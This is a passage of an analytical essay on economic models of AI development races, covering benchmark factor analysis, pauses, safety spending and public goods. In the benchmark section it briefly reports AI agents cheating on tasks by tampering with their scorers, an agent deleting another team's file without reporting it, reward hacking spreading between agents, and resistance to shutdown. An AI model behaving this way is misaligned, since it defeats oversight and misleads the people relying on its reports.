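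Factor analysis, a family of statistical methods, addresses the question more directly by looking for a few hidden traits that could explain why many scores rise and fall together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies it to eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. A single trait explains 47% of the variation and fits badly, while three explain 77%. One of the three is strictness in refusing requests, and models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Another, which shows up in a test of truthfulness, is almost unrelated to strictness (a correlation of 0.01).

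Some evidence supports using one number. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compares 24 models on 37 behaviours and finds that one general factor explains 60% of the variation. Of the 37 behaviours, 36 correlate with this factor, strategic deception almost perfectly. The exception is self-preservation, which is almost unrelated to the rest. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) also reports that a few factors capture much of the variation, though it uses a small number of models. One number may work quite well in a narrow domain. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) finds that a single factor dominates when models refuse many kinds of harmful requests, more strongly in one set of prompts than in another.

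The studies that favour one factor and the one that favours three disagree less than they seem to, since shares of 60% and 47% are not far apart. The number of factors also depends on which tests are included.

Even a strong general factor would be weak support for using one number in a race model. It would show that today's models tend to be good or bad at many things together, perhaps because their developers use similar training methods, but not that the next dollar a developer spends on safety improves all of them. An average is also not much use if a single weak point is enough to cause a catastrophe. It is worrying that self-preservation falls outside the general factor, because a model resisting shutdown is one of the usual scenarios in which developers lose control.

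### One developer, several levels

Models from the same developer can behave very differently, which suggests that a developer doesn't have a single level of safety. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published figures from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. The test measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between Neon and Flash is wider than the gap between Neon and the best model in the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's models also differ: Claude Opus 5.5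 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%.

Developers also rank differently depending on the hazard. Google's newest models do worse than those of OpenAI and Anthropic on cheating, but Faisal reports that they are among the strongest at resisting instructions planted by an attacker.

Some of the gap between the Google models may have little to do with how careful Google was. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation, and the Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line. If a developer's safety improved steadily, its older models would also behave worse than its newer ones, and a single number that changed over time could still describe it. The spread within the Gemini 4 generation, from 8.0% to 19.5%, is harder to explain this way, although the estimates are rough. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

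We also can't convert these rates into a probability of catastrophe. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report it. Nobody knows how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when this happens in 60% of runs instead of 8%. The rates also don't show what each developer spent on preventing this behaviour.

Cheating is hard to count. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its counts reflect what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model.

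The rate can also change a lot with the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on groups of agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model with a low rate in one test might therefore cheat often in a team, so part of its safety depends on the system and organisation around it.

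## Does safety effort mean going slower or paying for research?

Even if one number describes how safe a developer is, it isn't clear what the developer gives up to raise that number. In the 2013 model, it gives up speed. A developer could do that either by waiting or by moving money, staff or computing power from building the AI to research on making it safe.

A company with 100 researchers might need ten months to build a powerful AI. It could finish on time and then hold the AI back for two and a half months while the researchers stop work. Or it could put 20 of them on safety from the start. The other 80 would then need twelve and a half months to build the AI, and in that time the 20 would do about 20 person-years of safety work. Both plans delay the AI by the same amount, but the first makes it safer only if somebody outside the company uses the extra time well.

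The effect of a pause depends on which reading is right. If safety comes with time, a pause makes the next AI safer whatever developers do. If safety comes from research, a pause helps only to the extent that somebody does research during it, and it may do harm if it also cuts funding for that research. On either reading, existing systems stay in use, so a pause does not by itself remove any danger they already pose.

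### Safety as a purchase

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its spending of scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

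If a firm can spend its budget only on speed and safety, every dollar it takes from speed goes to safety, so a rule that limited speed would automatically fund safety research. Real companies have other uses for the money. A company barred from training a larger model could spend more on selling its current one, or simply cut its costs.

The main result is that when more firms share the same total pool of resources, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Above a critical number of firms, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway.

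A simple example shows why this can be rational. Suppose that three equally matched firms are racing, that an AGI that goes well is worth 10 to the winner, and that each firm loses 100 if doom occurs. If the risk of doom is 20%, achieving AGI has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so a firm with no rivals would not pursue AGI. But a firm with two rivals is exposed to doom whether it races or not. If it stays in, it wins a third of the time and expects 0.8 × 10/3 − 20 = −17.3. If it drops out and the risk stays the same, it expects −20. Dropping out makes sense only if it brings the risk below 17.3%. In an account of the work from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda says the firms reason that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

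According to the same account, if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer course, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave them all better off. This might explain why the heads of some AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule that binds everyone removes some of the pressure to cut corners.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can increase both its safety and its speed. So a government that restricts computing power to slow a race between two or three firms might make the race more dangerous.

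Jensen and colleagues reach a similar warning from a different direction. They have no fixed pool. Each developer buys as much computing power as it likes at a price r, then splits it between performance and safety. With Xp units for performance and Xs for safety, it gets

performance p = B·Xp^β,

safety s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance that the developer causes none. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how strongly extra computing power improves safety and performance. The important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as the system performs better. Performance makes no difference to safety if θ is zero, and better systems are easier to make safe if θ is negative.

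Whether slowing the race through a higher price for computing power reduces the danger depends on θ. Substituting the formula for performance into the one for safety shows that s is proportional to Xs^α·Xp^(−θβ). If a developer responds to the price by cutting both Xs and Xp to a fraction f of what they were, s changes by a factor of f^(α−θβ), so s rises only if θ is greater than α/β.

For example, let α and β both be 0.5, and suppose that two developers, each with four-to-one odds of avoiding disaster, cut their computing power to a quarter. Their performance halves. If θ = 2, each developer's odds double to eight to one, and the chance that neither causes a disaster rises from 64% to 79%. If θ = 0, the odds halve to two to one, and that chance falls to 44%. The policy and the loss of speed are the same in both cases, but when θ = 0 the developers give up safety research they needed and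 gain no safety from being less capable.

Jensen and colleagues find the same condition, θ > α/β, when they compute equilibria between identical developers who choose the split as well as the amount. They tested it at many parameter values but did not prove it, and they have no estimate of θ. They suggest that cheaper computing power might sometimes help, citing a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as the models grow. That finding is weak evidence for choosing between a tax and a subsidy.

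They also consider subsidies for a single developer. A small subsidy can make things worse, because the unsubsidised rival reduces its safety effort to keep up. If the subsidy is large enough, the rival can hardly compete, and the favoured developer can use its cheap computing power for safety. The probability of disaster can then be as low as one likes, provided that disaster would harm the developers and the prize for winning is fixed. This no longer strictly holds if developers also value better performance for its own sake.

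A government may not even be right to favour the more careful developer. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. When only the winner can cause a disaster and the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart, it is better to subsidise the safety-conscious one. But subsidising it can do harm when their beliefs differ moderately.

This model does not include time, so it cannot represent a pause directly. But a government that enforced a pause by restricting computing power would reduce an input to both safety research and speed.

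### Safety as delay

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh make the opposite assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Their two firms spend nothing on safety. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g whatever the firms do. It represents the state of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) or how well prepared institutions are. Each firm chooses only its speed, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing at full speed), and g lies between 0 and 1.

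Let D be the distance by which the more capable firm is ahead of the threshold. The hazard rate is

λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0,

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0.

The constant λ₀ allows for a jump in danger as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. The function φ starts at zero and never falls as the distance grows, though it may flatten out. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Suppose that g is 0.5 and that the hazard is 0.2 a year for each unit of distance, with no jump. The firms start at the threshold and race for a year, which puts them half a unit ahead. Then they pause, and the threshold takes another year to catch up. The chance of disaster over the two years is 9.5%, and half of the hazard builds up during the pause. If the firms had instead moved at half speed for two years, they would have reached the same capability on the same date with no risk. The timing of a delay therefore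 matters a lot in this model, because firms that sprint and then wait still face risk until the threshold catches up.

Would profit-seeking firms go slowly? A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If a firm slows from full speed to the pace of the threshold while its rival races on, it gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. If both slow down together, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because each gains from the other's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two costs with the "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold exactly as unattractive as the actual, rising one. They get three regions:

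- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that are level on the threshold can't sustain pacing (keeping to the threshold). Even a joint slowdown costs more than it saves.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because it pays a leading firm to slow down for a while even when its rival never does.

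With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, where both firms would prefer to pace. With the same technology, the firms may either pace or race, depending on what they expect of each other. A firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If it expects the rival to pace from then on, slowing down is worthwhile. If it expects the rival to race forever, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to it and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so it races.

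If safety advances faster, both boundaries fall, because firms give up less by keeping to its pace. At g = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2. More danger also favours pacing. But pacing has to start in time, because a leading firm that is already far ahead of the safety threshold would have to wait so long, and run so much risk while waiting, that it prefers to race forever.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide a new model until deployment can race unseen and build a lead before its rival responds. Where both equilibria exist and the hazard is capped, pacing survives only if the lag between building and deploying a model is short enough.

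The fixed rate g is convenient, but it means that firms cannot become safer by paying for research. A firm that paused and moved all its staff to alignment research would be no safer than one that paused and did no research. That may be roughly right for a small firm that relies on the work of others, but it is hard to believe for two firms that together employ many of the people who could do the research.

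### Danger that is already here

The risk that continues during Fudenberg and Koh's pause is what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, which accrues for as long as a technology of a given level exists. Stockpiled nuclear weapons are one source of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast state risk with transition risk, which comes from developing something new, as when a laboratory switches on an AI with unknown properties.

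If all the risk is transition risk, no option is safer than stopping, but if some of it is state risk, stopping forever eventually leads to catastrophe. A steady hazard of 0.1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of surviving for five thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would face the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if the shock were repeated enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe. Long-term survival requires reaching a condition in which the hazard falls towards zero.

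Slowing down doesn't necessarily reduce transition risk. Suppose the hazard from development is proportional to speed raised to a power ζ. If the world moves through a range of technologies at half the speed, the hazard in each year falls by a factor of 2^ζ, but the transition takes twice as long, so the total risk is multiplied by 2^(1−ζ). When ζ = 2, slowing down halves the total risk. When ζ = 1, it makes no difference, because each experiment has its own fixed chance of disaster and the same experiments still happen. When ζ = 0.5, the total risk rises by 41%. Stopping has a different effect from slowing down because some of the experiments then never happen.

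With both kinds of risk, there may be a speed that minimises the total. Suppose that crossing a dangerous range at speed v takes 1/v years, that the state risk is 1% a year, and that the transition risk for the whole range is 4% times v (the case ζ = 2). The total hazard is then 1%/v + 4%·v, which is 5% at full speed, 4% at half speed and 5% at quarter speed. In a newer version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that the speed that minimises total risk is above zero whenever there is any state risk, and that it "may easily be high".

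All of this assumes that safety comes with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much depends on that assumption with an example in which safety improves with time instead. The hazard is A·x, where A is the level of technology, which makes the world more dangerous, and x = 1/(1 + t)² falls as protective policies and tools improve. If technology grows slowly, as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is 14%. If it grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Acceleration is disastrous here because it brings the danger forward without speeding up the protection.

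Fudenberg and Koh make the same assumption when they let safety advance at a fixed rate. Much of the disagreement about slowing down therefore comes from different views of what makes safety improve. Delay postpones better protection if it comes mainly from advancing technology or from richer societies choosing to pay for it, but lets protection catch up if it comes mainly from committees meeting, laws passing and researchers thinking. Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasise the first possibility, but they say they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies. In their main model, growth helps partly because it brings strict regulation sooner.

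### Time and research in one model

The economist Li Gan combines both readings in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Capability F runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state risk at capability F, and k(F)·Ḟ is the transition risk, which is proportional to the speed of progress Ḟ. Gan calls them state hazard and step hazard. The stock of safety knowledge S reduces both. With the usual amount of safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would otherwise be.

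Safety knowledge grows partly with time and partly with money. Each laboratory starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. Half of the usual growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power. The other half is proportional to the square root of the share that goes to safety research, so a laboratory that quadruples this share gains safety knowledge only 1.5 times as fast.

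Three laboratories then race for a commercial prize. Gan compares the race with a common rule, which sets the same share of capability research for all of them so as to maximise their total expected payoff:

| Arrangement | Safety share | Capability share | Months from F = 0 to F = 1 | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Race with more safety research | 25% | 75% | 16 | 53.6% |
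| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 5% | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule | 5% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The laboratories race because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds but keeps all the benefit of being early. The common rule accepts another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, while a racing laboratory will wait a month only for a reduction of at least 8.3 points. If only one laboratory slows to the common pace, the other two slow down only a little, and the risk falls to 57%.

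The common rule leaves the safety share at 5% and sends the freed computing power to customers, so its entire benefit comes from the extra time. Raising the safety share to 25% during a race adds money for safety research but no time, and it reduces risk much less. Combining a 25% safety share with a coordinated pace brings the risk down to 4.1%.

Money does so little in the race mainly because of the square root. With five times the safety share, the laboratories learn only 1.6 times as fast, so 18 months of research is worth 29 months at the usual rate, compared with 69 months under the common rule. The laboratories also respond to greater safety by going faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which is all they have left. This has a smaller effect. If they had stayed at 50%, Gan's equations would give a risk of about 46%, still far above 4.1%.

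The comparison would be very different if safety knowledge grew in proportion to the computing power spent on it, so that five times the share produced five times the learning. With the laboratories still racing at 75%, the same equations would then give a risk of about 3.5%. Gan's other headline figures would not change, because they all keep the safety share at 5%. So the finding that money can't replace time depends on an assumed curve for the returns to safety research.

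The other inputs need the same caution. The 18 months and the number of laboratories, like the 75%, come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan then chooses the strength of competition so that racing laboratories put 50% of their computing power into capability research. The 18-month race is therefore an input to the calculation, and only the 69 months is a result. If being early mattered half as much for winning the prize, the race would take 29 months and carry a 49% risk.

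Even the rate at which research makes AI safer comes indirectly from forecasters' judgement. In the same worked example, the forecasters put the risk at 40% under a policy in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause and picks the figure of 0.086 a month to match. Lowering the 75% risk at full speed also changes the results. If that risk is 25%, the common rule still lowers it, to 3.8%, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

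### When an extra month raises the risk

We can use Gan's formula to work out when a pause does more harm than good. Suppose the laboratories stop capability research for L months and then continue exactly as they would have without the pause, with the same computing power. Let η be the state risk per month when the pause begins, after allowing for the safety knowledge they already have. Let R be the total hazard that would still lie ahead without a pause, and σ the monthly growth in safety knowledge.

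During the pause the transition risk is zero, and the state risk falls from η as knowledge grows. Adding it up over L months gives η(1 − e^(−σL))/σ. The extra knowledge then reduces the hazard ahead to R·e^(−σL). The total is

η(1 − e^(−σL))/σ + R·e^(−σL).

Making the pause slightly longer changes this total at a rate of e^(−σL)·(η − σR). So an extra month raises the risk whenever

η > σR,

that is, when a month of standing still is more dangerous than the part of the future hazard that a month's learning removes. The length of the pause so far makes no difference to the answer, because learning reduces the danger of waiting and the danger ahead in the same proportion.

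Two extreme cases are easy to see. If existing systems pose no danger, η is zero and every extra month helps. If nobody learns anything during the pause, σ is zero and every extra month does harm, unless existing systems are perfectly safe. In between, the answer depends on when the pause comes and what the laboratories do with it. Without a pause the risk is 75%. Gan's baseline figures give the following risks with a pause of one month:

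| Start of the pause | Safety research stops too | Safety research continues | Safety research also gets the idle computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 73.6% | 72.0% | 68.4% |
| Month 15 (F = 0.5) | 75.2% | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| Month 17 (F = 0.75) | 78.5% | 77.8% | 76.4% |

At the start, existing systems are fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so even a month's pause without safety research helps a little, because some learning continues without dedicated computing power. By month 15, a pause helps if the laboratories continue safety research and does slight harm if they don't. If safety research continues as usual, a pause starts to do harm at about month 16. By month 17, it does harm even if the laboratories move all the computing power from capability research into safety, because systems at that level are very dangerous to keep running and little further development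 remains.

These figures depend on every judgement in Gan's scenario, including the assumption that state risk and transition risk contribute equally to a full-speed race. The result for month 17 also depends on Gan's choice to count hazard only until F reaches 1. Gan argues that an AI which surpasses human scientists and is still under control could help to align its successors. If serious danger continued beyond that point, more of it would lie ahead at month 17, R would be larger, and a late pause could be worthwhile after all.

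## Who gains from safety effort, and who pays for it?

A developer that pauses, or pays for safety research, bears the cost itself. If this prevents a catastrophe, its rivals and everyone else benefit too. Economists call something like this a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they paid, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. A stable climate is a standard example. Because people can free ride, enjoying what others pay for, those who act separately tend to supply too little of a public good.

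The 2013 race model contains only part of this problem. A losing team may benefit from the winner's safety effort, except when enmity is 1, because a rival's success is then worth no more to the losing team than a disaster. Nobody benefits from the losers' safety effort, because only the winner's affects the risk of disaster.

### When only the careless suffer

Han and colleagues leave the public good out of their main model. When a careless developer has a setback, it loses its own payoffs, while a careful rival loses nothing. Modellers still use this assumption. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for example, language models play a similar race in which each company faces a private risk that grows with its own unsafe choices.

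In a supplement, Han and colleagues make a careful developer lose a fraction γ of its payoff when a careless rival causes a disaster. This makes little difference in short races, because a careful developer facing a careless one has already lost the big prize and has little left to lose. In long races it makes carelessness more common, because developers in this model copy whoever is doing better, and sharing the loss lowers the payoffs of careful developers but not careless ones. For example, suppose the market is worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1 and nobody monitors. Developers that start out careful and then copy their rival's last move have an advantage over careless ones when the risk is above 25% if losses are private, or above 50% if they are fully shared.

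Even then, a careless developer is in no extra danger from a careless rival. The formula for a meeting between two of them stays the same, and each keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p. If each could independently ruin both, that probability would fall to (1 − p)². In a short race where careless developers work 1.5 times as fast, everyone would then be better off if all were careful whenever p is above 18%, rather than 33%. So the range of risks in which regulation does harm depends heavily on who suffers from a disaster.

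### Three ways to combine efforts

If many developers' efforts matter, a modeller needs a rule for combining them. Economists traditionally added them up. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other rules, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with the defence of a city.

- **Total effort:** the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of everyone's work.
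- **Weakest link:** each person builds a stretch of the wall, and the enemy comes over the lowest.
- **Best shot:** there are several walls, and only the highest matters.

In an example with three identical labs, each unit of safety effort lowers the payoff of the lab that makes it by 1, and every lab gets a benefit of 3·ln(1 + E), where E is the labs' combined effort. The marginal benefit of effort is 3/(1 + E) for each lab and 9/(1 + E) for the three together, so returns diminish as E grows.

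Under total effort, each lab stops adding effort when 3/(1 + E) falls to 1, so the labs supply E = 2 in total. Their joint best is E = 8, where 9/(1 + E) falls to 1. The gap widens as labs join: ten labs would still supply 2, but their joint best would be 29. Small differences between labs also have large effects. If one lab had a benefit of 4·ln(1 + E), it would supply 3 units and the others none. Varian shows that, in general, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort.

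Under the weakest-link rule, suppose all three labs choose the same level x. A lab that does more gains nothing, because the lowest effort still determines E. A lab that does less saves 1 per unit but gives up 3/(1 + x), which is at least 1 as long as x is no higher than 2. So every common level from 0 to 2 is a Nash equilibrium. The best level for the three labs together is also 2, because each extra unit of E takes an extra unit of effort from all three, and their combined gain, 9/(1 + x), equals 3 at x = 2. No lab can free ride, since one that does less lowers its own safety along with everyone else's. The danger is mistrust, because labs that expect one another to do nothing will do nothing. Varian finds that the labs reach the best equilibrium if they move in turn and can see what the others have done.

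This good result requires the labs to be alike. If effort costs one lab 2 per unit, it will supply no more than 0.5, and the others have no reason to exceed that, although the best level for all the labs together is 1.25. The others would gain by paying part of that lab's costs. It also helps if the labs know one another's costs. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg find that even the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient when each participant knows only its own costs.

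Under best shot, one lab supplies 2 and the others nothing, while the best joint outcome is for one lab to supply 8. The labs cannot split the work, because two labs that supply 1 each achieve only E = 1. Each lab would rather another did the work, because the lab that supplies 2 gets a net benefit of 1.3, while each of the other two gets 3.3.

| Rule | E in equilibrium | Jointly best E | Joint net benefit in equilibrium | Joint net benefit at best |
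|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 2 | 8 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| Weakest link | Anything from 0 to 2 | 2 | 0 to 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Best shot | 2 | 8 | 7.9 | 11.8 |

People seem to respond to the rule. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), participants contributed in turn under each rule. They free rode least under weakest link and most under best shot, as theory predicts.

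The legal remedy differs too. Under total effort, Varian recommends fining whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply, with the fine equal to the others' losses. A lab that had to count its two rivals' losses would act as if its benefit were 9·ln(1 + E), and would supply 8 units of effort. Under weakest link, making labs compensate one another for every failure does not work in general, because a lab that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful, and one careless lab puts them all at risk. Varian instead recommends a negligence rule, under which a lab pays only if its care fell below a set standard. In the example, a standard of 2 would also give the labs an effort level to coordinate on.

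### Which rule fits AI safety?

Alignment research seems closest to best shot. If one lab publishes a reliable method, everyone can use it, and a second, worse method adds little. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, suggest this rule for breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) and conclude that funders should concentrate resources on the key technical problems. But research often progresses through many partial results, which is closer to total effort. A method that works on one lab's models may fail on another's, and labs share only part of what they learn. If the method is expensive to apply, publishing it still leaves a weakest-link problem among the labs that must apply it.

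Careful deployment looks more like a weakest-link problem, since one reckless release may be enough for a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the AI industry. But it also predicts free riding and far too little care, which the pure weakest-link rule does not produce when labs are alike and trust one another.

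The missing piece is probably that separate risks add up. Under the product formula of Jensen and colleagues, a developer that is 90% safe and one that is 50% safe have a 45% chance of avoiding disaster. Ten more percentage points of safety raise that chance to 54% if they come from the less safe developer, and to 50% if they come from the safer one. The weak link's effort matters most, but the other developer's effort still reduces the risk, which is enough to bring back free riding. Suppose a disaster would cost each of three labs 100, and a precaution that costs one lab 2 lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point. The precaution is worth 3 to the labs together but only 1 to the lab that pays for it, so no lab buys it. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analyses a family of similar softened rules, called "weaker link", and finds that they give a single equilibrium instead of a range.

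A race adds another temptation to cut safety effort. When the teams in the 2013 model are equally capable, the least careful one wins, so the lowest effort determines the risk, as with a weakest link. But a team that drops below the others now wins a prize as well as saving money, so everyone supplying 2 is no longer an equilibrium. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives three separate reasons why a racing laboratory will not wait. It discounts the future, ignores the danger to others, and wants to win the contest. Making it pay for the danger to others would not remove its incentive to win.

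Security against model theft is hard to assign to any one rule. If several labs hold equally dangerous models, a thief can target the least protected lab, so the weakest-link rule applies. If one lab is far ahead, its security matters most and the other labs' security adds little. When labs exchange warnings about attacks, their efforts add up, as under the total-effort rule. Better security at one lab might also harm its rivals by sending thieves to them.

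Thieves also adapt to defenses. In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender's cost of effort, relative to what it has at stake, is lower than the attacker's, the defender does just enough to make the attacker give up. Otherwise, the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacker keeps trying. A lab whose models a hostile government wants to steal could well be in the second situation.

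### The people outside the labs

So far only the labs have had anything to lose. Suppose everyone else now has a combined benefit of 90·ln(1 + E), ten times that of the three labs together. The best level for society then rises from 8 to 98 under total effort, and from 2 to 32 under weakest link. The labs' own incentives have not changed, so the level they reach is still at most 2.

This makes the weakest-link result much less reassuring. Even if the labs trusted one another completely, kept every promise and reached the safety level that is best for them, that level would still be far too low for everyone else. An agreement among developers solves only the problem between them. Making developers account for the losses outsiders would bear requires something more, such as regulation, liability or payment for safety work. Blomquist and colleagues note that a handful of countries may produce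 most of the risk, though the consequences reach people everywhere.

### The "suicide region"

One might still hope that developers would stop if the catastrophe were bad enough for themselves. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. Two players are racing to deploy AGI, which is worth V if it turns out to be safe. This happens with probability π. Otherwise each player loses D. The first to deploy, the leader, also pays a cost I, and the follower gets a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are

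leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player wants to lead if leading pays more than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels when we subtract one from the other, leaving

(1 − 2S)πV − I.

Suppose V is 100, π is 80%, I is 20, D is 1,000 and S is zero. The expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 20 = −140 for leading and −200 for following. Both are large losses, but leading is better by 60. If D is 10,000 instead, the payoffs are −1,940 and −2,000, and leading is still better by 60.

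With D at 1,000, a player prefers leading to following once V exceeds 25, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds 275. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, because players in it deploy even though their expected payoff is negative. Raising D to 10,000 moves the top of the region to 2,525. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts people to the danger, would not slow the race by itself.

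The loss from a catastrophe cancels out when a player compares leading with following, because the player faces the same chance of catastrophe either way. In Tan's comparison, somebody deploys now, at the present level of safety, whatever the player does. Tan attributes the cancellation to the catastrophe harming both players equally, but equal harm is not necessary. Each player compares only its own payoffs, so the loss would still cancel for both if one stood to lose 1,000 and the other 10,000.

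We can test this by relaxing it. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys at once if the player holds back. If the rival holds back too, nobody deploys for now, and we can count that as 0. With S at zero, deploying then beats holding back by

πV − I − (1 − q)(1 − π)D.

D drops out of the player's decision only if q = 1. With the numbers above, the player deploys only if q is above 70% when D is 1,000, and above 97% when D is 10,000. So a worse catastrophe deters the player unless it is practically certain that its rival will not wait. A warning shot that raised both players' estimates of D could slow them down.

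Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this. In a nuclear standoff, a side that holds back preserves the peace, so D does not cancel, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan also discusses a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan says the results differ because the RAND model's players are deciding whether to start racing, whereas in Tan's model the rival is already racing by default.

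*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also models a race that is already under way, but in its model greater danger gives firms more reason to pace themselves. A leading firm that slows down reduces the danger to itself because its rival does not instantly take its place at the frontier. More patient firms are also more willing to pace themselves.

D also matters again when the players differ in safety. If a player thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with probability π₂, leading beats following by π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂). Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. A player that believes itself five percentage points safer than its rival gains an extra 50 from going first, so greater fear of catastrophe makes it race harder. The term is negative if the player thinks its rival is safer. If the gap is ten points, the player should let the rival win, because the 100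 it would lose through the added danger outweighs the 60 it would gain. The same applies if holding back would delay the rival's deployment until AGI was ten points safer, which is plausible in a model where safety improves with research time.

How close q is to 1 in the real race depends on the competitors' intentions, which can't be determined from the model. Tan cites OpenAI's closure of a safety team in 2024 and the acceleration of the US and China. These suggest that the competitors are in a hurry, but they don't show that each would deploy immediately if the other stopped. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up, which makes sense only if he thinks rivals might slow down too.

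Tan's remedies change the payoffs. In the example, someone who counted both players' losses would not deploy until V reached 525. The leader would also wait until then if it faced a penalty of 2D, or 2,000, for deploying an AGI that proved unsafe, or if the follower received 48% of the prize. Tan concedes that no one could deposit twice the loss from global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still help. The 2D penalty also assumes that only the two players would suffer losses. If everyone else stood to lose 8,000, the penalty would have to be 10,000, and deployment should wait until V reached 2,525.

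Tan also allows for reliable monitoring. A leader that sees its rival is far from being able to deploy has no reason to hurry, which amounts to a q of zero. But a lagging player that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system.

### Safety as a global public good in policy

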